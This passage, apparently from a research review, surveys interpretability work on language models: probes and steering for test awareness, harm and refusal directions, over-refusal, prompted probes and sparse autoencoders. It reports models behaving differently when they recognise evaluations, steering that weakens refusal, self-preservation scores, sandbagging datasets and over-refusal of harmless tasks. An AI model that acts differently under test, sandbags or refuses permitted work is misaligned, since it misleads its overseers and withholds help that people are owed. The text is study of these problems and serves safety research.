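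The same uncertainty affects methods that use a probe to make tests more realistic. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite 371 role-play prompts and kept the versions that Nguyen and colleagues' probe rated most like ordinary use. Across six models, the rate of deceptive replies fell by an average of about 25 percentage points. But the researchers also had Claude remove headings and other structure, and some rewrites changed the task. One prompt told the model to play an employee spreading rumours about a colleague. In the rewrite, a user asked for advice on spreading such rumours, and a model might refuse that request whether or not it suspected a test.

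### Sixteen matched pairs

Another way to avoid the format problem is to state the context explicitly and keep everything else the same. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau did this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026), using 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. One version of a pair might begin "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The test direction is the average difference between the two versions' activations at the last token.

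Heidari and colleagues studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At its best layer, the direction made from the word "evaluator" separated WildChat conversations from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. Random directions stayed near 0.5. Nothing in the training pairs would have led the direction to track format, so this is better evidence that the models represent context than success with a standard probe would be. But MASK and WildChat also differ in topic, style and length, as the researchers acknowledge, and the direction may partly track any of these. Applying it to Devbunova's four groups would be a more demanding test.

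In Nemotron 49B, the direction separated MASK prompts from WildChat prompts at the last token only in the first few layers. When activations were averaged over the whole prompt, the later layers separated them backwards, with an AUC of about 0.3, so MASK prompts looked more like ordinary use than WildChat prompts did. A threshold set on two other benchmarks gave below-chance accuracy on MASK, so which side of the direction means "test" depended on the benchmark.

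Two Olmo 3 models have public checkpoints from different stages of training. In both, the separation already existed after pretraining. Fine-tuning on example conversations strengthened it and changed the direction, which then stayed almost the same through the remaining stages.

The probe's score had little relation to how clearly the models' replies showed awareness of being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 replies to MASK prompts from each model and had GPT-5.4 rate this awareness from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The rank correlation between the rating and the probe's score never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value at any layer. A high correlation was not possible, because when only 5% of replies score above zero, even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would reach only about 0.38. The comparison with random directions is more informative,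 since in four of the six models the strongest correlation from random directions was higher than the probe's.

The ratings depend on the judge's instructions. With a looser prompt and a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.4 found some awareness of being tested in 57% to 67% of replies from the chat-trained Olmo models, compared with 3% to 6% under the stricter rules. In most of the extra cases that Heidari and colleagues read, the model reasoned about an assigned role and did not mention a test.

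Steering had a clearer effect on what the models wrote. Pushing the activations towards "evaluator" raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Pushing the other way changed little because the ratings were already close to zero. So steering can make a model write about being tested, but perhaps only because it makes words about evaluation more likely. The study didn't measure whether steering changed the models' honesty. The main side effect was that Qwen3-32B returned empty replies at some combinations of layer and strength.

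### A model that marks its tests

All these studies label prompts by their source or by what they state, so the labels don't show whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to get that information by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its reply whenever it takes a prompt to be a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. Researchers call a model like this, trained to have a property they want to study, a model organism.

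The organism marked nearly every MMLU question but only 5% of HarmBench prompts, which fits Devbunova's finding that probes didn't label HarmBench as a test. It marked 94.3% of HarmBench prompts when the system prompt said that the model was being evaluated, so the symbol depends on more than format. Format may still have had some influence, because the training examples with the symbol came from benchmarks and those without it came from WildChat.

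Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether probes could predict the symbol from activations just before the model began its reasoning. The direction from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.49 on three of four datasets, no better than guessing. It reached 0.93 on the fourth, but in that dataset the first word of the prompt predicted the symbol almost perfectly. The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.66, and two other methods of reading activations had medians of 0.72 and 0.63.

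These results are compatible with Heidari and colleagues' AUCs above 0.7. Separating a benchmark from WildChat requires only some typical difference between the two collections, whereas Donnelly and colleagues had to separate prompts within one collection. An evaluator who wants to discard only the results that test recognition distorted needs to separate prompts within a collection. The evidence comes from a single model organism, and the probes came from the original model, whose activations may differ from the organism's.

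### Steering models to behave as if in use

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, suppressing that recognition should reveal how it would otherwise behave. Hua and colleagues tested this in 2025 with another model organism, which Donnelly and colleagues describe. The model added type hints, a kind of optional annotation, to its Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Steering it towards ordinary use reduced the type hints. This is a good test of the method because the researchers, unlike evaluators of an ordinary model, knew how the model was supposed to behave in each setting.

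Donnelly and colleagues steered their own model organism along the direction from the 16 pairs. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained the symbol when the model was steered and when it was told that it was not being evaluated.

| Prompts | No intervention | Steered towards ordinary use | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 90.6 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 79.1 | 0.5 |
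| HarmBench | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| WildChat | 14.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

A direction that barely predicted the symbol could still change how often it appeared, another case in which how well a direction predicts an output doesn't match how well it steers it. But steering had the least effect on the prompts that the model most often identified as tests. The steering strength was chosen to avoid reducing performance, and stronger steering might have suppressed the symbol more but reduced performance. The instruction worked far better, although a model that distrusted its evaluators might ignore it.

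Suppressing test recognition doesn't necessarily make a model behave worse. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers. Steering it towards ordinary use made harmful requests from HarmBench 7.5 percentage points less likely to succeed, and steering it the opposite way made them 7.5 points more likely to succeed. Random vectors had no such effect. Across 35 models, telling the model that a grader would assess its reply reduced compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 points on average, and telling it that the situation was real also reduced compliance, by 5.8 points.

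Anthropic has used this kind of steering in its own assessments. For Claude Opus 4.6, it inhibited representations of evaluation awareness during automated audits, tests of harmful behaviour by AI agents, tests for deception and sycophancy, and a biology benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers similar experiments. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that card, steering against test awareness and related concepts made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts. The steering had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and the steered model still misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

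The increase in cooperation with misuse has two possible explanations. The model may have been refusing partly because it recognised the tests, in which case its steered behaviour is a better guide to how it behaves in use. Or the steering may have weakened refusal directly, because the test direction overlaps with directions for harm or caution. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show whether any disturbance increases cooperation, but not whether the test direction affects only test awareness. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, steering with features for sycophancy raised test awareness about as much as steering with features for scheming.

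A steered test that finds no change is also hard to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing test awareness in Nemotron 49B barely changed the model's self-preservation score, while steering the opposite way lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. The first result is some evidence that test awareness wasn't masking a stronger bias. But only 0.8% of the model's replies contained words about being tested to begin with, so there was little visible awareness to suppress. In the same model, Heidari and colleagues found that the test direction could point the wrong way.

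## One direction for harm or several

Most experiments on harmful prompts group topics such as weapons, fraud and hate speech under one label. A developer may want to act on only one of these, for example to make a model refuse more questions about weapons without refusing more questions about medicines. Steering can't do this if the model represents every kind of harm along one direction, because any change along it affects both topics, but it could be easy if each kind of harm has its own direction. Most of the evidence points to something in between, with a large shared part plus differences between categories, so the developer's chances depend on how those differences affect the model's behavior.

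### Angles between categories

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each of the 11 risk categories in CatQA, a set of harmful questions grouped by topic. In Qwen2 7B, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for the other categories. The equivalent average for refusal directions was 0.89. So the harmfulness directions depend more on the kind of harm than the refusal directions do.

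Even directions with a cosine of 0.6 between them would have a lot in common. If all 11 directions had the same length and every pair had a cosine of 0.6, each direction would have a cosine of about 0.80 with their average, and 64% of its squared length would lie along that average. If the cosine between pairs were 0.89, the share would be 90%.

Such cosines are hard to interpret, though, because they depend on the choice of harmless prompts. Suppose the average activations for weapons, fraud and harmless prompts are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have nothing in common. Subtracting the harmless average gives (1, 0, −1) for weapons and (0, 1, −1) for fraud, and the cosine between these directions is 0.5. All of that similarity comes from comparing both categories with the same harmless prompts, as Zhao and colleagues seem to have done. Differences in topic instead lower the cosine.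 Weapons prompts mention guns and fraud prompts mention bank accounts, so their directions differ even if the model represents their harm identically.

Zhao and colleagues' steering results are better evidence that the differences matter. Using the reply inversion task, they gave Qwen2 harmful instructions from the hate category and subtracted a harmfulness direction to change its reply to "No". The direction for hate changed the reply for 100% of the instructions, as did the direction for adult content. The direction for political campaigning changed it for only 32%, and the average of all the categories' directions for 52%. Each figure is from the layer where that direction worked best, and all of them are for hate instructions only.

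Olmo 3 7B has public checkpoints from throughout its training, so researchers can see when such differences arise. Across 39 checkpoints, the directions for seven categories of harmful prompt from the BeaverTails dataset never merged into one. Their cosine similarities with a general harm direction changed sharply in roughly the first thousand training steps, then stayed fairly stable. Violence and non-violent crime remained close to the general direction, while privacy violations remained furthest from it. Later fine-tuning on example conversations brought privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to it.

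Some of the grouping was already present before training, when the network's weights were random and it could not have represented harm. That part must come from words and sentence forms that the categories share, so the angles alone can't show how much of the later structure involves harm. But training did add something that the model uses, because directions from late in pretraining could change how often the finished chat model refused, while directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made its output incoherent. Directions from after chat training had a much stronger effect on refusals.

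A detector for harm in general may need only the part of the representation that categories of harm share. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) fits one harm direction per layer using a mixed collection of prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between harmful prompts' activations and the layer's harm direction was near zero up to about layer 8 and rose to 0.4 or more in the last layers. For harmless prompts, it stayed near zero on average. The pattern was similar across categories of harm and in three other models.

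### Removing the shared part

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) paired every harmful prompt with a harmless one similar in topic and form, instead of using a shared set of ordinary prompts. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis, and the harmless prompt asks for one to grow heirloom tomatoes. They built 100 pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories, and another 100 drawn about evenly from all of them. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.

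At every layer, they computed the difference of means at the last token of the instruction. The 100 pairs for a category c give a category vector v_c, and the mixed pairs give a general harm vector v_g. The category residual is what remains of v_c after removing its component along v_g:

residual = v_c − (v̂_g·v_c)v̂_g,

where v̂_g is v_g scaled to length one. This is the same arithmetic as ablation, applied to a direction instead of an activation. If v_g is (3, 4) and v_c is (4, 3), for instance, their cosine is 0.96 and the residual is (1.12, −0.84). It is at right angles to v_g and 28% as long as v_c, so two vectors can be closely aligned and still leave a sizeable residual.

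The matched pairs also help with a problem with measuring at this token. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, in 71 pretraining runs, harm scores measured there largely reflected which token ended the instruction. In each of the 11 pairs that Park, Jeong and colleagues print as examples, both prompts end with the same punctuation mark, so the difference of means should mostly cancel that effect.

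They then tested whether the residuals affect a model's judgement of harm, using a version of the reply inversion task. They added a residual to the model's activations on a harmless instruction and counted how often the reply changed from "No" to "Certainly".

The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence changed the most replies in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The other five, including malware and fraud, did little or nothing. The categories ranked very similarly across models, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97. All the pushes within a model had the same length relative to the general harm vector, so the weak effects of some categories' residuals indicate that a push of that size is not enough by itself to change the reply.

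The residuals could also make the models refuse harmless requests, but the models agreed less on which categories did this most, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.80. The residual for adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked only fifth in Llama. A category's effect on the model's judgement also only imperfectly predicts its effect on refusals. In Qwen, the residual for hate raised the share of "Certainly" replies by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of the requests, while the residual for illegal activity raised the share by only 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1%.

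Park, Jeong and colleagues think the weak residuals mostly represent a category's topic and the strong ones also represent harmfulness. The test can't fully support that, because the model should already reply "No" without steering. A residual that made an instruction seem even less harmful would look the same in this test as one that did nothing.

Some of the residuals could lower the model's judgement of harm because of how they were built. The general vector comes from an even mix of the categories, so it should be close to the average of the category vectors, and the 11 residuals should then add up to roughly zero. If the residual for hate points towards greater harm in some respect, the others must together point the opposite way. Steering harmful instructions along the weak residuals would show whether any of them lowers the model's judgement of harm.

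In another experiment, the researchers added a residual at one layer and measured the activation's cosine with the general harm vector at later layers. Most residuals raised this cosine more than random directions did, even though they started at right angles to the general vector. The effect was greatest when the residual was added in the middle or later layers, and it grew as the residual was scaled up. Later layers apparently convert some of the category-specific signal into a general one.

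This makes it harder to act on one category alone. Suppose the developer adds a residual for weapons to every prompt. The residual has no component along the general harm vector at the layer where the developer adds it, but by later layers the model may represent a question about medicines as more harmful too. It also isn't clear which residual to use, because CatQA lists weapons under illegal activity and weapon making under physical harm. The developer could instead use conditional steering, which would steer the model only on prompts about weapons.

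### Overlap between harmful and useful prompts

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) question whether even the shared part is specific to harm. They compared activations from three sets of 5,000 prompts: mathematics problems from MATH, harmful prompts from BeaverTails, and toxic text from ToxiGen. If models had a distinct region for unsafe material, the two harmful sets should overlap with each other more than either does with mathematics. In some models, a harmful set overlapped more with mathematics than with the other harmful set.

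Their measure works as follows:

1. Collect the activations for one set of prompts at one layer.
2. Find the directions along which these activations are largest, and keep just enough of them to account for a chosen share of the total squared length, such as 90%. These directions span a subspace.
3. Do the same for another set of prompts.
4. Take the cosine between each direction kept for one set and each direction kept for the other. Square the cosines, add them up, and divide by the number of directions in the smaller subspace.

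The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.02. For every pair of prompt sets, the subspaces overlapped more than chance would predict.

Two classes can overlap completely by this measure and still be easy to separate. Suppose activations have two coordinates. For both harmful and harmless prompts, the first coordinate averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. The second averages 0.5 for harmful prompts and −0.5 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first coordinate accounts for 99.7% of the squared length in each class. If the chosen share is 99%, each subspace contains only the first coordinate, and the overlap is 1. But the averages on the second coordinate are ten standard deviations apart, so a linear probe would make almost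 no mistakes. If both coordinates were kept, the overlap would still be 1, because each subspace would be the whole plane.

Activations vary with topic, language, length and sentence form, and harm can be a small part of that variation, as it seemed to be in Llorente-Saguer's models. Ponkshe and colleagues' prompt sets also differ in form. So do the replies, which matters because the activations come from the last generated token. The overlaps therefore cannot establish their claim that safety is not linearly separable in language models.

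The overlaps are more relevant to whether an intervention would affect other behaviour. Removing every direction along which harmful prompts vary strongly would also remove much of what the model uses for mathematics. Subtracting one difference of means is a much smaller change, and the overlaps are little help in predicting its side effects.

Ponkshe and colleagues also examined changes to a model's weights. They found that the changes from later harmful training were not concentrated along the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most, but that changes along these directions had unusually strong effects on both harmful and useful behavior. When they kept half of these directions, harmful training of a small Qwen2.5 model led to a harmfulness score of 1.92 out of 5, compared with 1.74 for random directions, and training on mathematics led to an accuracy of 55%, compared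 with 53%. When they trained models on a mixture of harmful and useful examples and removed the part of the weight change along these directions, both harmfulness and mathematical ability fell.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by pruning individual weights. Removing weights chosen for their role in one category of harmful output also reduced harmful output in almost all the other categories, and these weights were largely separate from those needed for harmless tasks. Both results can be true, because the directions of greatest change in training don't have to contain the small set of weights that matter most for harmful output. The pruning result is evidence that the categories share a mechanism rather than each having its own, but it concerns how models write harmful text, not how they represent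 harmful prompts.

### Several directions for refusal

Refusal has a similar mixture of shared and separate parts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 kinds of refusal, from refusing hate speech to refusing requests that are too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for these kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. All but one of the directions were computed using the same pool of harmless prompts, which could by itself produce cosines of about 0.5. The grouping of the directions is more informative, with refusals on safety grounds in one cluster and refusals due to missing information or abilities in another.

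The researchers tested steering on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each kind. Steering along each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Similar results are unsurprising when steering is strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything. The direction for incomplete requests in Llama 3 8B is a better test because it had a weaker effect, raising refusals to 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of harmless ones. Refusals of both kinds of prompt also rose together at lower steering strengths.

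The wording of the refusals varied more. Steering with the direction for questions that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that it isn't. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the directions for safety refusals produced warnings about harm or illegality. A developer who steers with a hate-speech direction would therefore get refusals that sound as if they concern hate speech, even when the user asked for a recipe.

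The directions' effects were much less similar under ablation. In Gemma, ablating any one of the 11 directions eliminated at most 14% of the model's original refusals of harmful prompts, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 81%. The mixed direction also eliminated more refusals than any single direction in Llama (70% versus at most 39%) and Qwen 7B (87% versus at most 74%).

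A shared component would explain this, because averaging over many kinds of refusal should preserve what they share and cancel some of the rest. The low figures for single directions are still surprising, since Arditi and colleagues used one direction per model to largely stop 13 models from refusing harmful requests. The estimates here came from only 32 prompts per class, and the test pool covered more kinds of refusal.

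In sparse autoencoders for both Gemma and Llama, some of the features most associated with refusal appeared across many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one kind, such as legal disclaimers. Steering with the ten strongest features for a kind of refusal had much the same effect as steering with that kind's original direction.

### Refusals of harmless tasks

Over-refusal may have a different geometry from correct refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied over-refusal by embedding alarming text in ordinary tasks, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. They counted refusing to translate the question as a mistake, because the user wants a translation, not an answer. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and five kinds of task, but only translation and sentiment analysis produced over-refusals, 48 in total.

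In the middle layers, activations grouped mainly by task. Maskey and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group and runs from −1 to 1. The score peaked at 0.45 for tasks but reached only 0.17 for refused versus answered prompts within a task. A translation request the model wrongly refused was therefore close to the translation requests it answered and far from the harmful requests it refused.

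That seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that, at the end of the template, the activations of refused harmless prompts resemble those of refused harmful ones. But their prompts were not embedded in distinct tasks. When prompts are, the task can account for most of the distance between activations, and a small shift within the task's cluster may still be enough to cause a refusal. As with the overlapping subspaces, the largest differences between activations need not be the ones that determine the model's behavior.

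Maskey and colleagues then tested whether ablating the direction for harmful refusals would also fix over-refusal. It lowered over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it lowered correct refusals even more, from 65% to 20%. They compared this with an earlier method of theirs that steers differently for each task. That method eliminated over-refusal and preserved more of the correct refusals, but it still reduced them by more than half, from 65% to 30%.

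They later extended the data to 12 tasks and two more models. The table shows how much of the variation among the task-specific refusal directions a single direction could capture.

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

A single direction summarised harmful refusals fairly well in all three models. Llama was the only model in which it summarised over-refusals much less well. In Gemma, the average directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.90. Maskey and colleagues therefore describe the result for over-refusal as established in Llama and weaker elsewhere. So a correction designed for each task may have much less advantage over a single direction in the other two models.

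## Attempts to get a cleaner signal

A probe can miss harmful prompts because the activations don't distinguish them, or because the probe relies on the wrong part of the activations. The probe often seems to be the problem. For example, when Wang and colleagues asked models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered almost perfectly on datasets where the probes had failed. Researchers have therefore tried several ways to make the distinction easier to detect, from asking the model a question first to retraining it.

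### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested a method called prompted probing on OpenAI's GPT-4o. To check a conversation for violence, it works as follows:

1. Copy the whole conversation into a new user message as plain text.
2. Add a question after it, asking whether the preceding passage contains violence, and tell the model to answer "Yes" or "No".
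3. Run the model up to the point where its answer would begin, and record the activation of the last token.
4. Train a linear probe on these activations, using labels from people.

They compared this probe with an ordinary one, which had no added question, and with the model's own preference for "Yes" over "No". The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in expert-labelled passages, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. The prompted probe generally beat the ordinary one, most clearly with few labelled examples. With enough examples, it also beat the model's own answer, by a wide margin in detecting wrong factual answers.

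The prompted probes' advantage mostly carried over to unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes for harassment and violence on English text and tested them on other languages. They also trained probes for both categories on single messages and tested them on longer conversations. Among probes that did equally well on familiar data, the prompted ones matched or beat the ordinary ones in all four comparisons.

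Their explanation is that the question leads the model to gather information about the category into the last token's activation. At the end of an ordinary prompt, that activation only needs to contain what helps with the reply. Whether the text is violent may not help much there, but the model needs that information to answer the question.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) investigated which part of the added text matters. They used 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. Some of the added texts were instructions to begin the reply by classifying the input as "malicious" or "benign", or as "A" or "B" with no explanation of the letters. Others were unrelated to classification. The table shows how much each text changed the average AUC, in hundredths.

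| Text added after the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the input by its length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels improved the ranking about as much as the meaningful ones. Most of the gain therefore came from telling the models to classify, whatever the classes were, although classifying by length made Llama's probe worse. Qwen's probe had little room to improve because its average AUC was already 0.94. Probes that combine activations from many tokens also improved, though not in every case.

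The labels mattered much more at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the Llama probe caught an average of 31% of malicious prompts with no added text, 22% with "A or B" and 51% with "malicious or benign". The figures for Gemma were 18%, 35% and 42%, while Qwen's stayed between 30% and 35%. A developer who compared only AUCs on Llama could choose "A or B" and catch less than half as many malicious prompts as with "malicious or benign".

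David and Fomin also examined whether different kinds of attack share a direction. They computed a difference of means from all but one source of malicious prompts, then used it to detect prompts from the remaining source. On Gemma, the AUC was 0.74 without added text and about 0.93 with any of the added texts, even the fact about the ocean. The average cosine similarity between the directions for different sources was 0.18 without added text and 0.90 with an added request for a classification.

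Whether Gemma has a common direction for malicious prompts therefore depends on the text that follows them. Without the added text, a fitted probe still had an average AUC of 0.92 on held-out datasets, so the information was already present, but a simple difference of means missed much of it. Llama and Qwen had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.96 on the same difference-of-means test without added text, so Gemma's large improvement is not typical.

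A direction that transfers between sources may not represent harm, and David and Fomin state that they do not claim their probe detects harmfulness. They argue that trigger words can't explain the gain, because "A or B" contains no vocabulary about attacks. But the malicious prompts do contain such vocabulary, and the probe may respond to it. A stronger test would include harmless requests that sound dangerous. WildJailbreak contains some, but David and Fomin used only its malicious prompts.

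The method is also better suited to detection than to steering. David and Fomin add their text to a temporary copy of the model's stored computation, read the activations, and discard the copy before the model replies. This takes little compute and leaves the reply unchanged, but the activations they read play no part in the reply. A direction found in those activations might not affect the model's behaviour on the original prompt.

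Tillman and Mossing also worry that training might lead a model that monitors its own output to label its unsafe text as safe. The question added for a prompted probe would give the model a cue to do this, which an ordinary probe does not. They think this is not yet a problem because prompted probes did well at detecting GPT-4o's own factual errors, but the model in that experiment had not been trained to hide them.

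### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for a cleaner description of the activations themselves. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths, most of which are zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get an approximation x̂. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features),

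where λ sets the price of each active feature. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the prompt about killing a person had activation (4, 4). An autoencoder might describe it as 5 times a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) plus 1 times a feature with direction (1, 0), leaving every other feature at zero.

The features are learned without labels, so they might correspond to concepts that the model uses, which could help a probe generalise. An ordinary linear probe can spread its weight over thousands of coordinates and pick up many faint differences between two datasets, whereas a sparse probe can use only a handful of features. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, the sparse probe should find those and have too few features to pick up the faint differences as well.

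Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this idea on Gemma 2 9B. Their training set combined harmful prompts from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. They attached jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and made others harmless by adding an instruction that changed the task, for example to counting the words. The test set used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

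An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. The best single feature did worse, though training the autoencoder further on chat conversations narrowed the gap. Contrary to the team's prediction, probes that used five or more features were close to perfect on familiar prompts but transferred less well than the ordinary probe.

Part of the problem is that an autoencoder loses information. A linear probe trained on the approximation x̂ did slightly worse than one trained on x. The autoencoder may also have failed to learn harmful intent as a feature, or the model may not represent it as a single concept. The test can't separate these explanations. A sparse probe also had little room to improve on the ordinary probe, which was already almost perfect.

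The features were more useful for finding faults in the data. One of the features that best separated the classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts included questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the main comparison, which helped the ordinary probe too. But they note that Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar faults without an autoencoder, by looking at the texts an ordinary probe scored highest.

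Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether sparse autoencoders had an advantage under four difficult conditions: few training examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Sparse autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but combining them with ordinary methods did not consistently outperform a combination of ordinary methods alone.

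Tillman and Mossing got somewhat better results with an autoencoder of about 512,000 features for GPT-4o. They took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the passage. Probes trained on these values usually beat ordinary probes on the last token, but transferred worse in two of the four tests on unfamiliar data. Adding a question brought little further improvement, perhaps because both methods collect evidence spread across the passage.

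Some researchers dispute what the DeepMind result shows about autoencoders. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that a sparse probe might generalise no better than an ordinary one even if the autoencoder had perfectly identified every concept in the model. He would prefer a test in which people inspect the features and exclude those that look irrelevant, because it would take advantage of people's ability to understand the features.

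Another reader of the team's report suggested that the autoencoder might have found "schmarmful intent", a concept of the model's own that correlates at, say, 0.98 with the human label. A probe on that feature would lose accuracy wherever the two concepts differ, even though the feature described the model correctly. The reader proposed testing features on the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it is about to refuse. The Othello model shows that a model's concepts can differ from human ones in this way. But a monitor has to match the human label, and the ordinary probe did so using the same activations.

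### Detection and steering on the same concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods at both detection and steering, using 500 concepts from published descriptions of autoencoder features for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For detection, each method had to identify texts in which a language model had included the concept. For steering, another model gave each of Gemma's replies three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero.

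| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled texts greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score. Both results agree with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best one for steering.

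No direction performed nearly as well as prompting, which tells the model to include the concept. The best single-direction method, which trains one direction jointly for detection and steering, averaged 0.543. High detection scores need some caution, because counting words reached 0.914 without using the model.

The autoencoder's low scores may partly reflect poor descriptions of its features. Wu and colleagues say the automated process that generated these descriptions tends to focus on particular words and miss broader ideas. If a feature's description is wrong, steering with that feature will produce some other concept and score zero.

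In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested better labels for features by matching them to the tags, such as "baseball", that users put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum, favouring features with a strong effect on the model's output. Prompting still did better than steering Gemma 2 9B with these features, but on several forums steering scored close to the benchmark's figure for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

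This is good evidence that the original comparison underrated autoencoders, but the new one isn't a direct replication. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches and used simpler tags, while Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from a published list. The simpler tags may be why prompting scored higher too. None of this shows that an autoencoder has a usable feature for harmful intent. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for research than in products.

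### Better data and fewer directions

DeepMind's ordinary probe transferred almost perfectly, which is surprising given the failures that Wang and colleagues and Fomin reported. The training data may be one reason. Smith and colleagues had removed differences in formatting, and their data included harmful wording under both labels. A request for a phishing email was labelled harmful when it came with a jailbreak, but harmless when the user only asked for a count of the words in the request. A probe that responded only to the request for the email would misclassify one of the two prompts.

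Contrastive data like these also helped Devbunova's probes for tests, which stopped relying on format once both classes contained every format. But the two classes in Tsatsos's training set shared the same alarming words, and his probes still did much worse on OR-Bench. Contrastive data remove only the shortcuts that researchers thought to balance, so others may remain. DeepMind's probe may also have had an easier test, because the harmful prompts in AdvBench closely resemble those in HarmBench.

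If better data aren't available, a developer can limit which directions the probe may use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this with deception probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained on role-play scenarios and tested on three other datasets, including insider-trading reports and examples of sandbagging. The ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.706 on the insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

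They then described each activation by its position along 100 principal components. These are perpendicular directions, chosen in order so that each captures as much as possible of the variation in the training activations that the earlier ones leave. Probes trained on the test datasets, using the same 100 components, had AUCs from 0.87 to 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information needed to classify the test examples, but the probe trained on role-play had weighted the components wrongly.

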